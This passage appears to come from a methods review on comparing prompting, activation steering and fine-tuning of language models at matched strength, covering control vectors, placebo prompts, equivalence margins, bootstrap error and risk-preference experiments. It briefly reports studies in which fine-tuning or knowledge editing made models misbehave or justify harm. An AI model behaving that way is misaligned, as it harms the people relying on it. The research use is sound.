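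Matching on KL shows which mechanism changes choices most per unit of change in the model's output. This criterion suits someone who wants to keep the model close to the original. Steering ranks first on it, but lowers capability by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for prompting and 0.7 for fine-tuning.

Developers usually want to know which mechanism changes choices most for a given loss of capability. Matching on capability loss shows this, but it doesn't show which kind of caution affects choices most.

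The result under any criterion also depends on where the researcher measures the matched quantity. Sadeghi and Becker repeated part of their KL-matched experiment with a method that rotates activations towards a direction instead of adding a vector. A gate sets how far each activation rotates. For some directions in LLaMA and Qwen, the gate was two to ten times as open on the task texts as on the neutral sentences used to measure KL. For the mean-difference direction, it was about equally open on both. Matching KL on neutral text therefore allowed a much larger intervention on the task for some directions than for others.

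With a single strength setting, a researcher usually can't avoid the choice by matching on all three quantities at once. To match the prompted model at *d* = 1, steering needs *d* = 1 for the anchor, 1.41 for KL and 0.25 for capability loss. A full match exists only if these three values happen to be equal.

A researcher who varies the number of steered positions as well as the coefficient might be able to match two quantities. But each added setting helps only if it affects the quantities in different proportions from the existing settings, and the result may be a form of steering that nobody would otherwise use.

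### Does matching on an outcome bias the comparison?

All three matched quantities are effects of the intervention, and statisticians warn against holding such effects constant. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) illustrates the problem with a civics class intended to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers measure students' political interest after the class and compare only those with low interest. Students who took the class and still have little interest are probably the least likely to vote, with or without the class. The low-interest students who didn't take it include some whose interest it would have raised. The class could therefore appear to reduce turnout even if it increased it.

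Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. They found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014.

The same thing happens if a researcher matches individual responses from two versions of a model. Suppose caution scores average 50 in a steered model and 70 in a prompted one, and the researcher compares only responses that scored 60. Those responses are more cautious than usual for the steered model and less cautious than usual for the prompted one, so they probably come from different kinds of questions.

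Noise makes the match worse. If chance accounts for half of each response's distance from its model's average, new answers to the selected questions would average 55 in the steered model and 65 in the prompted one. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) describes this regression to the mean in policy evaluation and recommends against matching units on their outcomes.

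Dropping incoherent answers is a less obvious form of selection. Pinto fitted dose–response curves using only answers that passed a coherence check. Each case began with 200 questions, but one case kept in the main analysis had only eight pairs of chat and agent answers left at one strength. Those eight questions may differ from the other 192 in how easily steering changes the answer.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains a remedy called principal stratification, which groups units by the values the variable would take under both treatments. In a medical trial, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers can often only put bounds on the effect. Language models are easier to study because both versions of a model can answer the same question. A researcher can therefore compare the versions using only the questions that both answer coherently. The result applies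 only to those questions, and if answers are sampled randomly, a question may pass on one run and fail on the next.

When the researcher instead chooses a strength by its average effect, every version answers all the test questions, and the researcher doesn't drop responses based on their scores. This compares two fully specified interventions, such as steering at a coefficient of 1.4 and a "fairly cautious" prompt, and any difference in choices, apart from sampling error, comes from replacing one with the other.

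The objection still limits what we can conclude from the difference. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), controlling for a variable through which a treatment works leaves only the effects that bypass it. We can therefore attribute the gap between 8 and 6 points at equal anchor shift to an effect of fine-tuning unrelated to caution only if the anchor captures the whole trait. Otherwise, fine-tuning may have produced more of a kind of caution that the anchor doesn't measure.

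### Equally effective doses in pharmacology

Pharmacologists also compare treatments whose doses have no common scale. *Analysis of drug combinations* presents the view that drugs with curved dose–effect relations are properly compared by finding the amount of each that produces the same effect. In *A foundation for reference models for drug combinations*, the dose of drug 1 equivalent to a dose *u* of drug 2 is *f*₁⁻¹(*f*₂(*u*)), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two drugs' dose–effect curves. The researcher finds the effect of *u* on the second curve, then finds the dose that produces the same effect on the first curve, as in matching on an anchor.

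Anaesthesia is a close parallel. *Optimal doses of sevoflurane and propofol in rabbits* describes the standard measure of potency for inhaled anaesthetics as the concentration that stops half of subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus, such as a skin incision. Lack of movement is only one part of anaesthesia, according to the paper. Two drugs matched on movement may therefore differ in their other effects, just as two cautious models matched on gambles may differ in their investment advice.

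The comparison also shows why matching at one level may not be enough. The ratio between equivalent doses is the same at every effect size only if the two curves are identical apart from a rescaling of the dose, a case that *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* calls rare. The usual S-shaped curves meet this condition only if they have the same maximum and steepness.

Half-maximal doses don't avoid this problem when the maxima differ. According to *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a dose defined on the full scale from 0 to 1 is usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses.

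### Several levels, whole curves and dominance

The simplest check is to repeat the match at several levels. In *Steer Like the LLM*, the ranking of two steering vectors for Qwen2.5-7B reverses between two coherence levels. At a coherence of 80, the mean-difference vector had a higher trait score than a vector trained to make the prompted model's answers more likely, 74.8 to 69.5. At the prompted model's own coherence, the trained vector scored higher, 51.8 to 34.8.

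In other cases the order stays the same but the gap changes. Pinto found that Llama-3.1-8B needed more steering in the agent setting than in the chat setting, by 1.25 units at the 10% response level and 0.78 units at the 90% level.

However, testing at several levels can't settle a disagreement between criteria. In the invented example, doubling the anchor shift to 40 doubles the choice shifts to 12, 10 and 16, so their order stays the same. The order under each of the other criteria doesn't change with level either. A researcher could test a dozen anchor levels and find fine-tuning first every time without learning that steering leads at equal KL.

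The researcher can learn more by plotting the choice shift against the anchor shift, KL and capability loss in three separate graphs, each with one curve per mechanism. The strength *d* is not on any axis, so the mechanisms' settings don't need a common unit. This approach requires accurate measurements at several settings for each mechanism.

With whole curves, the researcher can look for dominance. One mechanism dominates another if it achieves every choice shift at no greater cost on any measure, and at a lower cost on at least one. The table shows what each mechanism in the invented example needs for a choice shift of 8 points:

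| | Strength *d* | Anchor shift | KL (nats) | Capability loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.33 | 26.7 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Steering | 1.60 | 32.0 | 0.13 | 3.20 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With these curves, prompting has a lower KL and a lower capability loss than fine-tuning at any choice shift. A developer who cares only about minimizing those two quantities can therefore reject fine-tuning without deciding how to weigh them. Steering has the lowest KL but the highest capability loss, so choosing between steering and prompting requires a judgement about how much each one matters. This comparison doesn't treat a larger anchor shift as a disadvantage. If the developer wanted cautious investment choices with as little general caution as possible, it would be one, and prompting would no longer be better than fine-tuning on every criterion.

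Dominance becomes rarer as the number of costs grows, because a worse result on any one cost is enough to prevent it. Averaging the costs makes dominance easier to establish but can hide exceptions. In SteerScope's efficacy–cost curves, no activation method dominated prompting on the composite cost, but Yang and colleagues note that individual methods could beat prompting on particular capabilities. Rankings based on small gaps are also unreliable. A modest error in measuring KL could reverse the order of 0.18 and 0.20 in the table.

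### When the ranges do not overlap

*Additive Dose Response Models* points out that when one drug produces an effect that another can't reach, no equivalent dose exists. The same problem arose with the rotation method. For sentiment, even the largest rotation left most directions in LLaMA and all directions in Qwen below the KL budget, so Sadeghi and Becker reported the comparison as undefined in those two models.

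Even when two mechanisms can't be compared at the same capability loss, one can sometimes dominate the other by shifting choices more with less capability loss. Suppose every usable prompt lowers capability by less than half a point and the strongest shifts choices by 9 points, while every useful steering coefficient lowers capability by at least 2 points and none shifts choices by more than 8. The strongest prompt then dominates every useful steering setting. If steering could instead shift choices by 15 points, neither mechanism would dominate, and the developer would have to decide whether the extra shift was worth the extra capability loss.

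A researcher can use regression to compare the mechanisms, fitting one equation to the average results at all the settings to predict the choice shift from the anchor shift and the mechanism. This is a reasonable way to smooth noisy measurements where the mechanisms' ranges of anchor shift overlap and the equation has the right shape, but where the ranges don't overlap, the answer depends entirely on the assumed shape.

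Suppose prompting and steering follow the same curve. Each point of anchor shift adds 0.4 points to the choice shift until the choice shift reaches 8, and the curve is flat after that. The researcher tests prompts with anchor shifts of 5, 10 and 15, which give choice shifts of 2, 4 and 6. The steering settings have anchor shifts of 40, 45 and 50, and all give a choice shift of 8. A straight-line regression with a common slope estimates that slope as 0.2, halfway between 0.4 for the prompts and 0 for steering. The average anchor shifts differ by 35 points, so this slope predicts that steering's average choice shift will be 7 points higher. It is only 4 points higher, so the regression estimates that steering is 3 points weaker at equal caution, even though both mechanisms follow the same curve.

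Fitting the regression to individual responses instead of averages would add the selection bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe. It is better to test weaker steering settings or stronger prompts until the ranges overlap. If they never overlap, the researcher can report each curve over its own range but has no basis for an estimate at equal caution.

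## Control conditions and statistical error

Matching intervention strength makes the mechanisms comparable, but it doesn't show that the trait caused their effects. Any strong enough intervention changes some of a model's answers. If a steered model chooses safer investments, it may have become more cautious, or the vector may have disturbed it in a way that happens to favour safe options. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a control that repeats the intervention without the trait and keeps everything else the same.

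### A control for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Control | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A random or label-shuffled vector | Layer, token positions and off-target KL |
| Prompting | An irrelevant prompt | Length and position |
| Fine-tuning | Training on neutral answers | Questions, amount of data and training recipe |

If the cautious version raises the share of safe investments by 8 points and its control raises it by 3, only about 5 points of the increase are due to the intervention's content.

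*The Quine Test* (2026) uses a 529-word text about ocean currents as a placebo prompt. It also reruns the baseline with new random seeds to measure how much the results vary when only the seed changes. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tests whether repeating an instruction at every step keeps a financial agent in its persona. Its placebo is regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. The estimated probability of the intended persona was 66.5% without repetition, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the real instruction.

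A prompt that assigns a different trait is a stricter control than a text about ocean currents, which gives the model no persona at all. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), simulated users with a risk-seeking persona left the neutral middle of the answer scale 99% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a punctual or detail-oriented persona. Having a persona therefore explains little of the movement.

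*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning datasets that make a model misbehave on subjects it was not trained on. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control on the same questions with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) instead creates its control by shuffling the training data so that each task is paired with content from another task.

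In a test of risk aversion, shuffling the answers may itself change the model's attitude to risk. If a researcher assigns "gamble" and "certain payment" to the lottery questions at random, the model may learn to be indifferent between them. Answers sampled from the original model would make a better control.

### SteerCheck: when a control vector resembles the target

A random vector is the usual control for steering, but it can be too weak a test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a task vector with controls of equal length. In Llama, the task vector had a normalised effect of 0.82 and no control exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the task vector scored 0.54 and a random vector only 0.18, but three vectors with some structure scored between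 0.61 and 0.67. Testing only the random vector in Qwen would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task.

Luo and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of control vectors in *SteerCheck*. They built a mean-difference vector against sycophancy from 128 pairs of answers and tested it in Qwen3-14B alongside 960 control vectors. They adjusted the coefficient of every vector until its off-target KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. The controls came from three families of 320:

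- random vectors, which can point in any direction;
- random vectors within the eight directions along which the activations vary most;
- label-randomised vectors, built from the same 128 pairs after randomly swapping which answer counted as sycophantic.

The effect is the change in the logit difference between the two answers, and it was 4.23 for the real vector. The last column of the table uses the cosine between each control and the real vector, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

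| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Label-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, so about a quarter of the real vector's effect could come from disturbing the model in any direction. The label-randomised vectors had effects much closer to the real vector's because many of them still pointed towards the target. All four that had a larger effect than the real vector had cosines with it above 0.80, so they were near copies of it.

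Random swaps don't remove the trait, because they shrink everything in the average by a similar proportion. Suppose each pair's difference contains the same trait component plus some quirks of its own. After random swaps, the trait components mostly cancel, but with 128 pairs their sum is still typically about √128, or 11, times the size of a single one. The quirks leave a remainder of similar relative size. The averaged vector is therefore short, but the trait can still be a large part of it, and raising the coefficient to reach the KL target restores the trait's strength. Adding more pairs doesn't help. The trait remainder is as likely to point away from the trait as towards it, so many of these controls had strongly negative cosines.

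To pass, the real vector had to beat all three families of controls at a significance level of 0.01, both on its average effect and on its effect on the questions that responded worst. On the average, it beat the first two families but not the label-randomised one, where four of 320 controls scored higher, giving a *p*-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.016. For the worst questions, Luo and colleagues used the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. This was −1.5, so at least seven questions had moved clearly in the wrong direction, and the vector failed this test against every family.

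The vector failed overall under rules fixed in advance, but this doesn't show that it had no specific effect. Reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90, which a general disturbance would not do. Failing to beat controls that are near copies of the vector is also weak evidence against it. The tests were possible to pass, since vectors for continuing English text in French passed all of them in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines of label-randomised controls to show how much of the target they retain. Raj also found that steering vectors had much larger effects than norm-matched, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls.

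Besides reversing the vector, Luo and colleagues ran another useful check. They asked factual questions with a user who was wrong, then with a user who was right. A vector against sycophancy should make the model correct the first user and still agree with the second. Steering improved the score for the wrong user in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but the score for the correct user stayed within the allowed loss of 0.10 in only one. In the other three, steering may have made the model oppose the user whether or not the user was right. A similar check for risk aversion would include gambles that even a cautious person should accept.

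### A Korean experiment with neutral training

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows why fine-tuning needs a control. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 examples to write short, plain Korean answers instead of long lists, then tested it on 8,139 ambiguous questions from KoBBQ, a test of social bias. The questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The original model chose a person on 18.6% of them.

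To separate the effect of the new style from the effect of training itself, Han trained control models on the same prompts with the same recipe. The neutral control learned from the original long answers. The length-matched control learned from those answers cut to the length of the restyled ones. A third control learned from short answers that kept expressions of uncertainty and clarifying questions. The table shows the change in how often each model chose a person, in percentage points.

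| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Neutral | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Length-matched | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, with uncertainty kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

The style itself had an effect of about 2.3 points, measured against a model given the same training with neutral answers. Measured against the original model, the effect appears to be only 0.82 points, because the neutral training moved the model in the opposite direction. In other experiments, neutral training might move the model in the same direction as the trait, and a comparison with the original would then exaggerate the trait's effect.

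The length-matched control was meant to show whether shorter answers caused the change. Its result fell between the other two, which Han had decided in advance to treat as unresolved. Shortening the answers had also reduced the share that expressed uncertainty from 51.5% to 23.5%. The models trained on these shortened answers still wrote long ones, with a median of about 1,300 characters, compared with 74 to 152 for the models trained on the restyled answers. The last control did produce short answers, but its three runs differed too much to show whether length mattered.

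Han controlled length more successfully by requesting it in the prompt. The restyled model's investment guidance included about 22 percentage points fewer of the expected risk warnings than the original's. When Han asked both models for answers of 400 or 800 characters, the gap fell to between 3 and 5 points, and at 100 or 200 characters it was indistinguishable from zero. Shorter answers can therefore produce most of the gap. These results are less certain than those from KoBBQ because Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had answered the investment prompts.

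### Showing that anchor scores are equal

A matched comparison assumes that the versions have equal anchor scores. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small test can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends setting in advance an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore, and then showing that the true difference is smaller.

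The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference could be as large as the margin in the positive direction, and the other does the same in the negative direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here are two invented results with a margin of 3 points:

| Difference in anchor scores | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
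|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | −2.9 to 6.9 | No | Not established |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

Only the second pair is a good match, even though its difference is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) reports four models with statistically significant differences between their scores on English and Korean puzzles, but these were at most 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10.

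*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly on the grounds that it is only about 0.2 standard deviations. In a matched comparison, the researcher can base the margin on how much a mismatch would affect the outcome. If each point of caution adds 0.3 points to the choice shift, an anchor mismatch of 3 points could account for a 0.9-point difference in choices. This margin would be acceptable when interpreting a choice difference of 5 points, but not one of 1 point.

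A researcher who didn't set an equivalence margin in advance can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such margins as upper limits on the difference, not as proof of equivalence. A claim that two interventions match on KL or capability loss needs a margin for the same reason.

### Including calibration error in the final result

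Even a well-chosen steering coefficient is an estimate, because different calibration questions would have given a slightly different value. The error in this estimate carries over into the comparison of choices.

In the earlier isotonic regression example, the fitted caution scores were 36 at a coefficient of 1.5 and 58 at 2.0, so a target of 50 gave a coefficient of 1.82. With different calibration questions, both scores might have been 4 points higher, which would give a coefficient of 1.73, or 4 points lower, which would give 1.91. If the choice shift rises by 11 points per unit of coefficient, either difference changes it by 1 point.

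Suppose steering beats prompting by 2.5 points on the test questions, with a standard error of 1 point from the choice of questions. If the researcher treats the steering coefficient as exact, the 95% confidence interval is 2.5 ± 1.96, or 0.5 to 4.5. If calibrating the coefficient adds an independent standard error of 1 point, the total standard error is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and the interval becomes −0.3 to 5.3, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

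Researchers can include both errors with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw a new set of calibration questions from the original set, with replacement, so some questions appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the calibration curve for each mechanism and read off new strength settings.
3. Draw a new set of test questions in the same way.
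4. Calculate each mechanism's choice shift at its new setting, then the differences between mechanisms.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Step 4 requires test results at several strengths around the chosen one, so that the program can interpolate between them. Each resample should use the same questions for every mechanism, so that errors the mechanisms share cancel when their results are subtracted.

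*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) resamples both calibration and test data 10,000 times. *A Free Knob* (2026) resamples only the test data and states that its intervals leave out calibration error. That is legitimate when the question is about one fixed system because, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) explains, the interval then describes the system exactly as its developer will use it. A developer who has settled on a coefficient of 1.82 can therefore use the narrower interval, but a researcher making a claim about steering and prompting at equal caution needs the wider one that includes calibration error.

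### Repeating training runs, prompt wordings and vectors

More test questions make the result for one trained model more precise, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. Suppose training runs differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of test questions adds a standard error of 1 point. The total standard error for a single run is √(4 + 1), or 2.2 points. Using ten times as many questions reduces it only to 2.0, while averaging three runs on the original questions reduces it to 1.5.

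In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a trend that appeared as training data increased in one series of runs but disappeared in the average of three new series. Variation between runs could also create a false trend in a dose–response curve for fine-tuning. Using the same random seed doesn't always remove this variation. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with one seed varied as much as six with different seeds.

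Three runs per condition are still few for a permutation test. Three trait runs and three control runs can be reassigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided *p*-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.10, even if every trait run scores higher than every control run. Han's restyled and neutral runs reached this limit. With four runs per condition, there are 70 arrangements and the lowest *p*-value is about 0.03.

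A new wording is to prompting what a new training run is to fine-tuning. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against treating one sampled answer as typical of its prompt. Treating one cautious prompt as typical of all cautious prompts would be a similar mistake.

For steering, a replicate is a vector built from a new set of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares vectors built for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Two such vectors could be matched in strength and still have different side effects, so a result from one may not apply to steering towards that trait in general. The researcher should also calibrate each new fine-tuning run, prompt wording and steering vector separately.

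Questions can also be less independent than their number suggests. Han's 8,139 questions came from only 264 templates. When Han resampled whole templates instead of single questions, the difference between restyled and neutral training remained clear (interval 1.2 to 3.6 points), but two of the three restyled runs no longer differed significantly from the original model.

### Separate questions for each step

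A matched comparison needs separate question sets for calibration, for choosing settings such as the layer or prompt wording, and for testing. None of these sets should include examples used to build a vector, train a model or fill a prompt, or close variants of those examples from the same template.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tunes its steering coefficients on half of the questions and tests on the other half. It repeats the random split with different seeds, so only 85% to 88% of the test questions were not used in tuning. Splitting the questions once, before any tuning, avoids this overlap.

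### Searching for side effects without a benchmark

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for side effects that existing benchmarks don't cover. The original and changed models answer the same prompts, which a program groups by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

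A second language model then tests the hypothesis on new prompts. It receives one answer at a time, without a label showing which model wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of each model. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the hypothesis passes. Because the search tests many hypotheses, Pope and colleagues use a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

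The search was first tested on a model secretly given one of 36 personas through its prompt. In every run, at least one group of prompts about a different persona revealed the hidden one, and on average 65% of such groups did. The search was then applied to three real interventions. One edited ten facts in a Llama model, including some related to Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but the search found that the edited model drifted into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union and was more likely to justify harm. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses about personality passed, so the search doesn't always report differences.

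Researchers could run Pope and colleagues' search on versions of a model changed by interventions of matched strength, though the original study didn't do this. Comparing each version with its own control, such as a prompted model with a placebo-prompted one, would filter out differences caused by prompt length or by training in general. Any side effect found this way would still need a direct test, because a hypothesis often combines several differences and can pass even if some of them are wrong.

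The search also depends on its prompts and can miss rare behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two similar methods on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both methods found real side effects of the training, but neither found the assumption.

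## Effects on choices at comparable trait strength

No published experiment appears to match prompting, steering and fine-tuning on trait strength and then compare the models' choices. Several studies compare two of the mechanisms, or different steering vectors, and their results suggest that models with equal trait scores often make different choices.

### How choices reveal an attitude to risk

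Revealed preferences are preferences inferred from choices rather than self-reports. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* uses a simple lottery to measure them. Agents choose between 50 game tokens for certain and a 50% chance of winning *n* tokens, and the researchers vary *n* from 10 to 180. An agent that cares only about the average payoff is indifferent at *n* = 100. A model's probability of gambling normally rises with *n*, and its indifference point is the value of *n* at which that probability reaches 50%.

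To turn this point into a risk attitude, economists often assume that *x* tokens have a value of *x*ʳ. An *r* of 1 means that the agent is neutral about risk, and a lower *r* means that it is risk-averse. The unmodified agents switched to the gamble at about 125 tokens, so

50ʳ = 0.5 × 125ʳ, which gives *r* = ln 2 / ln(125/50) ≈ 0.76.

These agents were mildly risk-averse, since they treated a gamble worth 62.5 tokens on average as no better than a certain 50.

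Agents with a risk-taking prompt switched at 20 tokens. No positive *r* can produce this, because even winning the gamble is worth less than the certain 50. The agents probably treated the prompt as an instruction to gamble and did not weigh the payoffs. A test of risk attitude should therefore include some choices in which one option is better regardless of the agent's risk tolerance.

Testing only one value of *n* can also mislead. If an intervention raises the probability of gambling from 10% to 30%, the model may have become more willing to take risks, or it may be choosing more randomly, which pulls every probability towards 50%. Testing several values of *n* can distinguish the two, because greater willingness to take risks moves the indifference point to a lower *n*, while randomness flattens the curve around the same point.

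Similar changes in choices can come from different decision rules. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) examines how much models bid to play the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite average payoff that people will pay only a little to play. Instruction tuning lowered the bids in 25 of 48 comparisons, but it brought the pattern behind the bids closer to the human one in only 10 of 42.

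### Risk aversion by prompt and by feature steering

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, raised risk aversion in Gemma-2-9B by prompting and by steering. They then measured the model's probability of choosing US Treasury securities over a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The prompts told the model to be more risk-averse than usual by 10%, 20% and so on. For steering, they increased the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature, labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts" in a public catalogue.

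Both interventions made the model more likely to choose Treasuries. The probability changed gradually under steering and in jumps under prompting. The jumps remained with smaller percentage steps and also appeared in the much larger GPT-5.5.

Part of this contrast comes from how Chen and colleagues set the steering strength. A setting of 50% aims to move the probability of the target option halfway from its baseline to certainty, so a baseline of 40% gives a target of 70%. They estimate the coefficient from the rate at which the log-odds change near zero steering. The steering scale is therefore based on the choice they are measuring, while the prompting scale is just a percentage stated in the prompt. Amplified prompts, like those of Dong and colleagues, might also have produced a gradual change. Behaviour can also change abruptly when probabilities change smoothly. In *Linear Personality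 Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the model's selections between personality statements changed in steps as steering increased, because an answer flips only at a threshold.

Another test by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of smoothness, because its steering scale doesn't depend on the outcome. The model classified about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price. The researchers either steered a positive-sentiment feature with fixed coefficients or told the model to be more or less optimistic by a stated percentage. The table shows the share of alerts that the model classified as good news.

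| Nominal strength | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| −50 | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| −30 | 64.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 30 | 70.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Steering again had a gradual effect. But the two columns overlap only at the unmodified model, so no steering setting matches a prompt. This undermines the comparison of trading strategies that followed. Steering towards pessimism raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, from 4.24 to 4.51, while the most extreme prompts lowered it to 0.28 and 1.67. But steering in that direction had moved the share of good news by at most 9 points, whereas the extreme prompts had moved it by 68 and 25. The strategy buys stocks with good news, so it can hardly work when the model finds almost none.

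Chen and colleagues also measured which economic concepts became more or less active when the prompt asked for 100% more risk aversion. The features for risk aversion increased most, but the largest side effect was about half as large. The affected topics included passive investing and beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Some of these changes may be appropriate, since a cautious investor has good reason to consider beta. Others may come from adding any sentence to the prompt, and a comparison with a placebo prompt would test this.

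The best evidence that prompting changes more than caution comes from a choice between two projects with the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. The first is better for any investor. The model chose it at every steering strength, but switched to the worse project as the prompts for risk aversion got stronger. It made a similar error on a factual question about bond prices and interest rates.

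Unequal strength is a less likely explanation for this difference, even though Chen and colleagues didn't match the interventions. If any of the steering strengths made the model favour Treasuries as much as the error-causing prompt did, a matched comparison would give the same result. We can therefore reasonably conclude that a prompt for caution can distort decisions that don't involve caution. The study doesn't show whether prompted and steered models with equal risk aversion would make different investments.

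### Vectors from choices, words and descriptions

The effect of steering on decisions also depends on how the researcher builds the vector. The experiments in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* compare three vectors in Gemma-2-9B:

- The choice vector comes from 3,000 choices between gambles that pay 0, 50 or 100 dollars. After each choice, the program kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one, so the gambles the model preferred survived more often. A regression then found the direction in the activations that best predicted these preferences.
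- The price vector comes from the same kind of regression, using the most the model would pay for each gamble.
- The word vector is the average difference in activations between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

The researchers tested the vectors on four gambles, including a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and the same choice with losses. The choice and price vectors made the model more risk-seeking or more risk-averse, depending on their sign. The word vector had little effect.

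The researchers matched these vectors only in length and in the range of multipliers, from −900 to 900, so the word vector may have needed a larger multiplier. They also picked the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles they reported results on. The study therefore doesn't show that choice vectors work better than word vectors at equal strength, though it does show that a vector built from one set of gambles can change choices between others, including gambles with losses.

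The ranking also varied with the test. When the model rated the riskiness of 150 activities, the choice vector had the largest effect in both directions. The price vector had a larger effect than the word vector when steering towards risk-seeking, but a smaller effect when steering towards risk aversion.

Kocielnik and colleagues controlled strength more carefully in four other models. They shifted the activations by one standard deviation along each vector and compared the effect with that of random vectors. They measured decisions with a card game and a balloon-pumping game, in which taking more risk can bring a larger reward or a loss. They measured self-reports with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities. The table gives median effects in units of the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects, and the researchers counted an effect as clear if it was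 above 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on decisions | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from instructions and from descriptions nearly match on self-reports, at 6.9 on the personality questionnaire and 6.6 over both questionnaires, but the instruction vectors had about nine times the effect on decisions. Much of that effect came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. Removing these cues from the vectors left only 32% of the effect.

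Matching on decisions doesn't guarantee equal behaviour either. Vectors built from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Two versions of a model that take equal risks with cards could therefore take very different risks with balloons. Stronger steering didn't remove the gap between self-reports and decisions, and Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering when they used prompts. When they combined two vectors to move reported risk and actual risk in opposite directions, they succeeded in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

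### Slopes as matched comparisons

Plotting behaviour in a new domain against behaviour in the original one shows how far a trait spreads at each strength. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) made such plots for five models they fine-tuned to give unsafe or sycophantic answers. For example, they trained models on unsafe medical advice and measured the share of unsafe answers about both medicine and DIY repairs.

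They convert each share to a probit, its position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The results then lie close to a straight line:

probit(new domain) = α + β × probit(training domain).

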